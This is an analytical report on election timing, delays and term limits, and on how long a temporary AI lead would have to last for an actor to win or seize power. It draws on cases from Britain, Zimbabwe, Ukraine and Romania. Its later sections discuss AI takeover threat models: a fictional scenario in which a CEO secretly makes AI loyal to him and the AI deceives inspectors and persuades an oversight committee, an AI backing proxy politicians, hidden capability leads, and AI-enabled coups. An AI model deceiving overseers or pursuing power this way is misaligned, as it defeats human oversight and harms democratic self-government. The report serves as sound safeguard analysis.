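The main parties governed together for most of both periods and agreed to the delays. Each extension was short, so ministers had to keep asking for another. In May 1945 Winston Churchill wanted the wartime coalition to continue until Japan's defeat. Labour refused, and Churchill lost the election that followed within weeks.

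The head of government can still change while a parliament's term is extended. Lloyd George replaced Asquith as prime minister in December 1916, during an extension and without a general election. When a country postpones an election, an assessor should therefore still check how legislators can replace the head of government.

The unelected House of Lords can veto any bill to extend a parliament beyond five years. The Commons can usually override the Lords after about a year, but the Parliament Act 1911 makes an exception for these bills. A government might try to use the Act to remove the exception first and then extend the term. In *Jackson v Attorney General*, a 2005 case about the hunting ban, most of the judges who discussed this tactic thought it would be unlawful, though the case did not depend on the point. A bigger weakness of the veto is that no law limits how many new peers a prime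 minister can have appointed, so a government could add enough supporters to pass the bill.

### Zimbabwe's seven-year terms

Zimbabwe recently postponed an election by lengthening terms of office, as the Septennial Act did. Constitutional amendments signed on 7 July 2026 extend the terms of the president and members of parliament from five years to seven and move the 2028 election to 2030, as ABC News' *Zimbabwe's 83-year-old president signs law to delay elections* (2026) reports. They also let parliament choose the president instead of voters. President Emmerson Mnangagwa had promised to step down in 2028.

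A two-thirds rule gives little protection against a term extension if the government can influence who sits on the opposition benches. Zimbabwe's constitutional amendments to extend President Mnangagwa's term needed two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 votes in the Senate. The Zimbabwean's *Senate passes constitutional amendments to extend Mnangagwa's term* (2026) shows how the government reached that number. The ruling party had 33 senators, and the 18 traditional leaders and two representatives of people with disabilities usually vote with it, which left it one vote short. The remaining votes came from the opposition. Sengezo Tshabangu had taken over the opposition's party structures with the ruling party's backing, recalled more than 20 of its legislators and filled vacancies with loyalists. The bill passed by 75 votes to four.

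The ruling party said Mnangagwa had to stay for continuity and stability, according to allAfrica's *Zimbabwe Constitution Amended to Extend President's Term* (2026). Supporters add that the two-term limit still stands, even though each term is now longer. Critics reply that section 328(7) of the constitution prevents a longer term from applying to people already in office, as Mbofana (2026) argues in *The Constitutional Court now needs to uphold and protect Zimbabwe’s supreme law*. On that reading, parliament could give future presidents seven-year terms but could not give Mnangagwa two more years.

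The Constitutional Court heard two of the challenges on 18 November and reserved judgment, according to allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026). Until it rules, an assessor should treat both 2028 and 2030 as possible dates for Zimbabwe. The lawyer Doug Coltart warns in The Zimbabwean's *Mnangagwa signs law extending his rule to 2030, scrapping direct presidential vote* (2026) that the new law could let a president start a new seven-year term whenever parliament holds a vote, so lawmakers might keep renewing their mandate without an election.

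In *Constitutional End Games*, Dixon and Landau cite research showing that since 2000 presidents have tried to get round their term limits in about a quarter of cases and succeeded in about two-thirds of those attempts. About one president in six has therefore stayed on. Most of those who tried sought to amend the constitution, and others persuaded courts to reinterpret it.

### Ukraine's suspended elections

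Ukraine has been under martial law since Russia's full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, and its laws forbid national elections while martial law lasts. A parliamentary election was due in October 2023. President Volodymyr Zelensky's five-year term was due to end on 20 May 2024, and by 6 December 2026 he had served more than two and a half years beyond that date.

Ukraine's parliament renews martial law about every 90 days. On 26 October 2026 it approved the 21st extension, which runs to 29 January 2027, according to h.ua's *Рада продовжила воєнний стан і загальну мобілізацію до 29 січня 2027 року* (2026). The vote was 293 to one, and a majority is 226.

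There is a strong case that Ukraine needs to postpone its elections. Russia occupies part of the country, millions of voters have fled abroad, and soldiers would have to vote and campaign from the front. In November 2023 the leaders of the parties in parliament, including Zelensky's opponents, agreed to wait until the war was over. But the president who proposes each extension also benefits from it, and nobody can say when the postponement will end. Until it does, voters who are unhappy with how the government is running the war cannot vote it out.

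Zelensky has put conditions on an earlier vote. In October 2026 he offered to work with parliament on changing the law if the United States secured a full ceasefire of at least 60 days (Укрінформ, *Зеленський*, 2026). In November he suggested that Ukraine could vote that winter if Russia agreed to a truce (ForUA, *Зеленський заговорив про зимові вибори та перемир'я*, 2026). Because the date depends mostly on whether Moscow and Kyiv stop fighting, an assessor can't calculate a minimum wait from the terms in Ukraine's constitution. If the fighting stops, a vote could follow within months.

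### English council elections in May 2026

Local elections are often easier to postpone than national ones. British ministers can change the year of an English council election by order, without a new Act of Parliament. In early 2026 the government planned to delay elections in 30 council areas where it intended to replace the existing councils with larger ones.

Hyndburn was one of the councils whose May 2026 elections the government planned to postpone. Its Labour leader had said in 2025 that the election would go ahead, but later asked ministers to delay it until 2027, and they initially agreed. On 16 February 2026, 80 days before polling day, the government dropped the whole plan after a legal challenge. Labour lost its majority in Hyndburn at the election.

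Electing people to a council that is about to be abolished costs money and takes up staff time during a complicated merger. Postponing the vote to 2027 would have avoided this, but it would also have given councillors elected in 2022 a fifth year in office while their party was doing badly in the polls. Outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more to those who asked for the delay. A challenger who had planned for 2027 would have had only 80 days' notice that the vote had been reinstated.

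### Romania's annulled election

Romania annulled its 2024 presidential election after people had voted. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom few had expected to do well, won the first round on 24 November with about 23 per cent of the vote. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the president released intelligence documents describing a coordinated campaign for Georgescu on TikTok. On 6 December the court annulled the whole election, two days before the run-off and after voting had begun abroad.

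The court found that the campaign had misled voters and given Georgescu an unfair advantage. It also pointed to undeclared funding, since Georgescu had reported spending nothing. Supporters of the decision could argue that the court had to act before the run-off, because if Georgescu had won, voters would have had to wait five years for the next election.

Opponents of the annulment included Elena Lasconi, who had come second and was due to face Georgescu in the run-off. They objected that judges had overruled millions of voters on the basis of intelligence reports that nobody had tested in public. No one showed how many votes the campaign had changed. The Venice Commission advised in January 2025 that courts should annul elections only in exceptional cases, and not on classified intelligence alone.

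| Date | Event | Days since the annulment |
|---|---|---|
| 6 December 2024 | The court annuls the election | 0 |
| 21 December 2024 | President Klaus Iohannis's term ends, but Iohannis stays on | 15 |
| 12 February 2025 | Iohannis leaves under threat of impeachment, and the Senate's president takes over | 68 |
| 11 March 2025 | The court upholds a ban on Georgescu standing again | 95 |
| 4 May 2025 | First round of the new election | 149 |
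| 18 May 2025 | Nicușor Dan wins the run-off | 163 |
| 26 May 2025 | Dan takes office | 171 |

The annulment delayed the handover by 156 days and allowed new candidates to stand. Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, had not stood in November 2024 but became president within six months of the court's decision. The annulment stopped Georgescu but did not reduce support for his politics. George Simion, who had backed him, won 41 per cent of the first-round vote in May, far more than Georgescu had.

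Romania's annulled election shows that covertly winning votes may not be enough for an AI-advantaged actor to take power if a court can act before the handover. But a government that had lost an election could abuse the power to annul by accusing the winner of using AI to manipulate voters, and such an accusation would be hard to disprove.

### Telling necessity from self-interest

Every government that delays an election gives a public reason, and that reason can be true even if the government also benefits from the delay. An assessor will learn more from the circumstances of the delay than from the stated reason.

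| Case | What stood in the way of voting | Did the main opponents agree? | End date when the delay began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1716 | A recent rebellion | No | 1722 |
| Britain, 1940–44 | War | Yes, most were in the coalition | One year at a time |
| Ukraine, since 2023 | War | Yes, in November 2023 | None |
| Romania, 2024 | Alleged breaches of campaign rules | Divided | None, though the government soon set a date |
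| English councils, 2026 (abandoned) | A planned merger | No | 2027 in Hyndburn |
| Zimbabwe, 2026 | Nothing | Some did, after a takeover of their party | 2030 |

The opponents' consent is probably the best sign that a delay is legitimate, because they usually have the most to lose from it. Zimbabwe shows that it also matters how those opponents got their seats. An end date matters too, but Zimbabwe and Britain in 1716 both set one, and a date gives little protection if the same majority can move it again.

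The strongest argument for allowing delay is that a vote held under bombardment, or without a large part of the electorate, may not produce a government that people accept. Rigid rules can also backfire. Dixon and Landau warn that making term limits harder to amend may push presidents towards other methods of staying in office, such as putting pressure on judges. The argument against allowing delay is that emergencies are easy to prolong and sometimes easy to invent. Countries can also hold elections in wartime, as the United States did in 1864 during its civil war, even though Abraham Lincoln expected for a time to lose.

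### Irregular elections and attempts to seize power

A party that loses an election has a reason to accept defeat if it expects another chance on a known date. Wilson (2016) builds on this idea in *Beyond First Elections*, arguing that regular intervals signal a commitment to keep holding elections and give rival groups a date to plan around. Wilson uses data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that rates political institutions around the world, to predict internal armed conflict from the pattern of a country's past elections. If that pattern breaks down, the losers have more reason to fight instead of waiting for the next election.

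Armed conflict includes more than unlawful attempts to take power, because some rebels want independence or local control instead. War also makes elections irregular, as it has in Ukraine, so a link between irregular elections and conflict would not prove that a missed election causes violence.

Dictators may even benefit from irregular elections. *Timing Matters* (Nygård, 2020) found that electoral autocracies since the Second World War lasted longer when their elections were less regular. Nygård attributes this to unpredictable dates, which make it harder for challengers and protest movements to organise. The link may also arise because secure dictators feel freer to move elections, a possibility the models only partly account for.

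Unpredictable election dates could keep a ruler in power and lead opponents to believe they can take power only by force. To check a country's record, an assessor can compare the last five or six gaps between elections with the legal maximum. Short gaps are normal where prime ministers can call early elections. Gaps longer than the maximum need an explanation, and two that weren't caused by a war or a disaster should greatly reduce the assessor's confidence in the published election date.

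### Delay protects the winner too

A fixed term delays challengers, but it also delays voters who want to remove someone they were misled into electing. Lengthening the term by a year adds only six months to a newcomer's average wait (d + T/2 + h) but a full year to the time before voters can replace the winner.

This table keeps the earlier assumptions of three months to get on the ballot and two and a half for the handover.

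| Term | Newcomer's average wait | Newcomer's chance of taking office within 12 months | Time in office before voters can choose a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 17.5 months | 27% | 2 years |
| 4 years | 29.5 months | 14% | 4 years |
| 5 years | 35.5 months | 11% | 5 years |
| 7 years | 47.5 months | 8% | 7 years |

Multiplying the last two columns gives the same answer in every row. For an actor that must take office within L months and would win at the first opportunity:

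expected time in office = (L − d − h)/T × T = L − d − h

When L is 12 months, this is 6.5 months, whatever the length of the term. A longer term makes a misled choice less likely but prolongs its consequences in the same proportion.

The choice between short and long terms therefore depends on how quickly a bad leader does harm. Long terms look better if the worst damage could come in the first few weeks, for example from starting a war, because they give bad leaders fewer chances to take office. If the damage grows with time, as a leader replaces judges and election officials one by one, short terms look better because voters can act before all of them are replaced. Recall could in principle shorten the wait to remove a leader without shortening the wait to gain power, but a recall petition can also bring a challenger to power early.

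Fixed dates also affect how well a government works between elections. In *Political Blockades and Election Timing*, Bierbrauer and Mechtenberg (2010) model a system in which a party that wins with the help of extreme voters can end up in deadlock. Early elections break the deadlock, so governments make decisions more often, but the decisions are worse. They think this harm probably outweighs the benefit. They also argue that a ban on early elections would be hard to keep in a parliamentary democracy, and Britain's experience in 2019 supports this.

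### What term limits add

Term limits cap the number of terms a leader can serve, but they don't help voters remove a leader at the end of the first. A two-term limit allows a president eight years in office if terms last four years and 14 if they last seven, so lengthening the term weakens the limit even when the number of terms allowed stays the same.

A term limit is most useful against a president who can keep misleading voters, because it applies however popular the president is. An election gives no protection if the same persuasion works a second time. Term limits also remove good leaders, and voters lose some influence over a president in the final term, who no longer needs their votes. Where the constitution allows only one term, as in South Korea and Mexico, voters never get to judge a sitting president at an election.

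Dixon and Landau count term limits in over 80 per cent of presidential and semi-presidential constitutions. They recommend a ban on consecutive terms over a lifetime ban, because presidents who may return later have less reason to cling to office. Their time out of power would also let rivals grow stronger. The risk is that a former president governs through someone else, as Vladimir Putin did while he was Russia's prime minister between 2008 and 2012.

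An AI-advantaged actor that backs politicians instead of standing for office could avoid a term limit by supporting a new candidate each time. Even an officeholder is bound by the limit only if others can defend it. Hungary's new eight-year limit should end Péter Magyar's time as prime minister by May 2034, but Tisza's two-thirds majority wrote that limit into the constitution and is large enough to remove it.

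## What the wait means for an actor with a temporary AI lead

A term limit can stop a leader who keeps winning elections, but an actor with a temporary AI lead may lose that lead before it can win even one. How much protection the wait for an election provides depends on how long AI leads last and whether the actor needs an election to gain power.

### How long AI leads last

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after March 2023, and the next-longest lead lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median stay was about seven weeks.

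The leading companies are close together. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164, though Fable was ahead on software engineering. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that newer models from the same two companies now top the index.

People who compare the models' answers also see little difference. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings based on which answers people prefer, and in March 2026 Anthropic, in first place, was only 22 points ahead of OpenAI, in fourth. Under the standard formula for these ratings, people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53 per cent of the time.

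The lead over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is longer. This matters because once an open model catches up, a campaign's opponents can use it without any company's permission. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the day a publicly available closed model first matched the best open model's score. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) covers only hacking and security skills. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, some kept private so that developers can't train on the questions.

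| Who is ahead of whom | Length of the lead | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The top public model over all others | About 7 weeks (median since February 2024) | The Decoder |
| Closed models over the best open one | 93 days on 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| Closed models over the best open ones, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Closed models over open ones, hacking and security | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
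| Closed models over open ones, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| American models over Chinese ones, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |

The average gap between closed and open models was four months, or 8 points on the index. At that rate, the 2-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 was equivalent to about a month. This estimate is uncertain because the margin of error on a single model's score is several points.

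All these figures may understate the lead, because they mostly compare models the public can use, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. But none of the figures measures persuasion. In British experiments, a tenfold increase in training power was associated with only 1.6 points more persuasion, so a three-month lead in general ability may win few extra votes.

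### A lead of three to six months

In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a fictional scenario Alex Kastner wrote for AI Futures Project in October 2025, one company is three to six months ahead of its American rivals in early 2028. That lead is longer than the public gap between leading developers today and close to those developers' lead over open models.

With a four-year term, a three-month lead that starts at a random time has a 6 per cent chance of including a polling day, and a six-month lead has a 12.5 per cent chance. Entry deadlines and the handover period reduce these figures. The table is again based on three months for a newcomer to get on the ballot and two and a half months for the handover.

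| What the lead must cover | 3-month lead | 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Polling day, backing someone already on the ballot | 6% | 12.5% |
| Polling day, with a new candidate | 0% | 6% |
| The day the winner takes office, backing someone already on the ballot | 1% | 7% |
| The day the winner takes office, with a new candidate | 0% | 1% |

Which rows apply depends on whether the actor still needs its advantage after the vote. A clear winner in the United States probably doesn't, because the remaining steps are mostly formal. A party that has to negotiate a coalition or a candidate whose victory is being challenged in court might still need it.

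As of 6 December 2026, the next US presidential election is 702 days away. If the top place keeps changing hands every seven weeks, it will change hands about 14 times before then. A six-month lead would have to begin after 7 May 2028 to cover election day, and after 20 July to cover the inauguration as well.

These are the chances for one particular lead. Some company will have the best model on 7 November 2028, but the election date makes it unlikely that a company which pulls ahead at some other time can use that lead to win. If whoever is ahead in November 2028 leads by a few weeks, its opponents will have AI that is nearly as good, but if the lead is a year, the election date gives almost no protection.

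### What Kastner's timetable shows

In the scenario, the head of the leading company secretly makes its AI systems loyal to him in August 2027, about 15 months before the presidential election and 17 months before the inauguration. A politician with close ties to him wins in November 2028 and appoints him special adviser. He gradually becomes more powerful than the president without ever running for office.

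A lead of three to six months would normally run out during a 15-month wait. In the story, the lead lasts because the government uses part of the wait to remove the competition that would have ended it. Early in 2028, it gives rival companies' computing power to his project in order to stay ahead of China. An assessor should therefore treat any plan to merge the leading AI projects as making the country more vulnerable, even if election dates stay the same.

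The wait delays the company chief's official role much more than his power. By the time the votes are counted, the company's AI is already in use across the economy, the government and the armed forces, and helps determine what people see on social media. Kastner describes the chief's position in August 2027 as essentially a winning one. Holding the election a year later would have postponed his appointment but left all of this in place.

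As an adviser to the president, he also avoids most of the rules covered so far. Entry deadlines and term limits apply to candidates, and voters can't remove an adviser. But the president can dismiss him at any time, and he needed his ally to win the presidency first. If the ally had lost, the next presidential election would have been four years later.

During the wait, the government set up an oversight committee in late 2027 that took away some of the chief's authority, and rival companies demanded the right to inspect his AI. Neither step made the delay useful, because the AI could persuade the committee and deceive the inspectors.

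Kastner wrote the story to show how such a takeover could happen, so it isn't evidence of how likely one is. The story also assumes that one company is far ahead, and AI Futures Project accepts that a takeover would be harder if several companies stayed close together. Public evidence suggests that several are close together now.

### Backing several people at once

Kastner's chief relies on one politician. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay about an AI that wants power for itself, argues that such an AI could support a "portfolio of human proxies". Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon all gained control of large countries with ordinary human abilities, so the writer sees no reason why a more capable AI couldn't help someone do the same. Those three were also lucky, but an actor that supports several people depends less on luck because it can concentrate on whoever is doing well.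 The writer still expects a very capable AI to find faster routes to power.

The essay began as an argument with a friend, who thought there was mostly "an efficient market for power", in which anyone who starts to gain a lot of power meets others who want it too. People also adapt. Unlike a computer, which can be secure one minute and hacked the next, a society that sees something strange will resist, even if it can't explain it. A reader comments that if everyone had persuasive AI, more people would compete for power, which might end up more evenly spread.

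The writer replies that societies sometimes become unstable, and that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance. An AI could also wait for a crisis. This argument is much weaker for an actor whose lead lasts months, because its rivals will probably have caught up before a crisis arrives. The actor might still be more persuasive than any human campaigner by then, but its opponents would be too.

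The value of a portfolio also depends on where the proxies are. Suppose an actor backs one candidate in each of 20 countries, and each has a 2 per cent chance of winning. By the earlier formula for several countries, the chance that at least one wins is about 33 per cent. If all 20 are in the United States, only one can become president, and backing more of them doesn't bring the election any closer.

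Every extra proxy is another person who might talk, or whose funding a journalist might trace. If each has a 5 per cent chance of exposure in any year, the chance that at least one of the 20 is exposed within two years is about 87 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the cases are independent, but more proxies and a longer wait both make discovery more likely. The friend's case is therefore strongest where the actor has to wait years for an election.

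Societies do resist, though sometimes only just in time. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the 2024 presidential election two days before the run-off. If Călin Georgescu had won outright in the first round, the ruling would have come after he had been elected president.

### Elected and unelected routes to power

The proxies in the essay could take power with or without an election. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers both possibilities and identifies three groups as most likely to attempt a coup: leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Of these, only a head of state would normally have been elected.

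Forethought's example of an elected route begins with someone who already governs. A head of state gains sole access to the best AI and uses it to win landslides, then turns the powers of the state against opponents and finally replaces the legislature.

Election schedules still slow down a leader who tries to gain power through landslide victories. In a country with fixed terms, the leader must wait for a scheduled election to win each landslide, and in a chamber with staggered elections, each landslide fills only some of the seats. A prime minister who can call an early election faces neither delay.

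The unelected routes to power depend on control of armed force. A coup doesn't have to wait for an election, but coups are rare in established democracies, largely because soldiers refuse to take part and expect others to refuse. Forethought warns that fully autonomous weapons could remove that check if a single person controlled them.

The calendar therefore matters most for an actor that is persuasive enough to win an election but can't take control by force. An actor that could do both might still choose to wait for an election, because officials and foreign governments are more likely to accept the winner.

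People also have to enforce election dates. Forethought is especially worried about leaders replacing electoral commission staff with AI systems loyal to themselves. An assessor who relies on a published date should check who runs the election as well as who can change the law.

### The United States and Britain in December 2026

This table gives the position on 6 December 2026.

| | United States | Britain |
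|---|---|---|
| Next scheduled chance | 7 November 2028, with the winner taking office on 20 January 2029 (776 days away) | By 15 August 2029 (983 days away), with a clear winner taking office the next day |
| Earliest early election | None for the presidency | Third week of January 2027 |
| Who must agree to it | Nobody can call one | The prime minister |
| Earliest change without a general election | At once, if the president dies, resigns or is removed | About a week after the prime minister resigns |
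| Who must agree to it | For removal by impeachment, a majority of the House and two-thirds of the Senate | Enough Labour MPs to unite behind one successor |
| What control would follow | The vice-president, or the winner in 2028, would run the executive. A new party could not win a Senate majority before January 2031 | The new prime minister would run the government and, with a majority, pass most laws. The House of Lords could delay some of them for about a year |

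A six-month lead that began today would end about 17 months before Americans choose a president. In Britain, protection against a quick election depends on the prime minister's decision alone, because a seven-week lead would be long enough for an election if the prime minister called one immediately.

An outsider who can't influence that decision gains little from Britain's flexible election dates, because countries with similar rules vote only slightly more often than countries with fixed four-year terms. The gap between the two countries is much larger for someone who has the prime minister's support.

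The American position will change as the election approaches. By late summer 2028, Britain might be less exposed than the United States if its prime minister doesn't want an early election.

The United States can also choose a new vice-president without an election. The president nominates someone, and a majority of each chamber of Congress must approve. Gerald Ford became vice-president this way in 1973 and president the following August, without winning a national election for either office. After the new Congress meets in January 2027, a Republican president would need at least seven senators from the other side to approve a nominee, if everyone votes. Control of the Senate is therefore a stronger safeguard here than the date of the next election.

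### Persuading officials instead of voters

An actor may not need voters if it can persuade the people who already hold power. In Britain the election calendar hardly limits this, since Labour MPs can replace a prime minister at any time. In the United States officials can't choose a new president early, but they can appoint advisers, award contracts and decide how to regulate AI. The calendar still limits how long the actor's influence lasts, because the actor may lose access when those officials leave office.

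Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described a gradual version of this to the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025. The small groups within American parties that choose the candidates might come to rely on biased AI systems run by large technology companies. She doesn't expect Americans to lose the vote, and elections would still take place on time, but they would decide much less because the candidates would all approve of what those companies are doing.

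Protection here has to come mostly from other safeguards, such as rules on lobbying and conflicts of interest. Officials also need advice from more than one AI supplier, so that no single company can shape what all of them hear. Forethought recommends giving the legislature as well as the executive access to the best systems. Public scrutiny helps too, but an AI changing a minister's mind is harder to notice than a campaign aimed at millions of people.

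### Choosing another country

If an actor must wait until 2028 to win power in the United States, it could look for a country that votes sooner. Election dates are therefore a weak limit on an actor that would be satisfied with power in almost any country.

The wait is a much stronger limit for an actor that wants control over advanced AI. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. No other government therefore has the same authority over the companies that make these models. China, whose models rank next, doesn't hold competitive national elections. An actor with this goal still faces the 776-day wait.

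Where election dates don't force the actor to wait, protection depends on the other country's courts, election officials and journalists. Smaller countries may not have the staff to detect a well-hidden campaign, so early warnings from foreign governments and AI companies would help them.

### Starting before the lead is visible

Public rankings show a company's models only after their release. Forethought points out that companies already use models internally for months before then, and that leading companies could hide their capabilities. When Forethought published its analysis in April 2025, companies had no duty to disclose what their internal models could do.

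The actor's chances improve if the lead begins in secret. If four secret months come before a visible lead of six months, the chance that someone already on the ballot takes office before the lead ends rises from 7 to 16 per cent. For a newcomer, it rises from 1 to 9 per cent.

An actor who keeps an AI lead secret still has to wait for the next election. A secret lead that began today would have to last almost two years to reach the next US presidential election, and most of the opinions the actor changed this winter would probably have changed back by then. But the actor could use the time to build an organisation, which lasts longer than the effect of a single conversation.

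The most helpful step is for companies to tell regulators and outside testers about their strongest internal models before releasing them. An assessor who has only the public rankings should add several months to any estimate of a lead.

### Already holding office

Someone who already governs does not have to wait for power. The entry deadline and the handover do not matter to them, and the next election is a threat because they could lose power.

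The end of the term still limits what the leader can do. The US president's term expires on 20 January 2029, and Donald Trump can't be elected again because the Constitution doesn't allow anyone to be elected president more than twice. A British prime minister can serve any number of terms and could call an election while the government's AI advantage was greatest. In both countries, the end of a term limits a leader's power only if the election goes ahead and the loser leaves.

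Courts, legislators and election officials therefore have to stop an incumbent from weakening those rules between elections. Forethought also recommends banning the use of government AI for party purposes and designing military systems so that no one person can control enough of them to stage a coup. These measures need to be in place before a leader gains the advantage, because afterward the leader can block them.

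Some of these safeguards can work against each other. Hadshar told Qureshi that government oversight might stop an AI company from seizing power but also make it easier for officials to abuse theirs. Measures that leave companies strong enough to resist a government might limit that abuse but make it easier for a company to seize power. An assessor should therefore ask who would control the best AI if a safeguard worked, and how soon voters could remove them.
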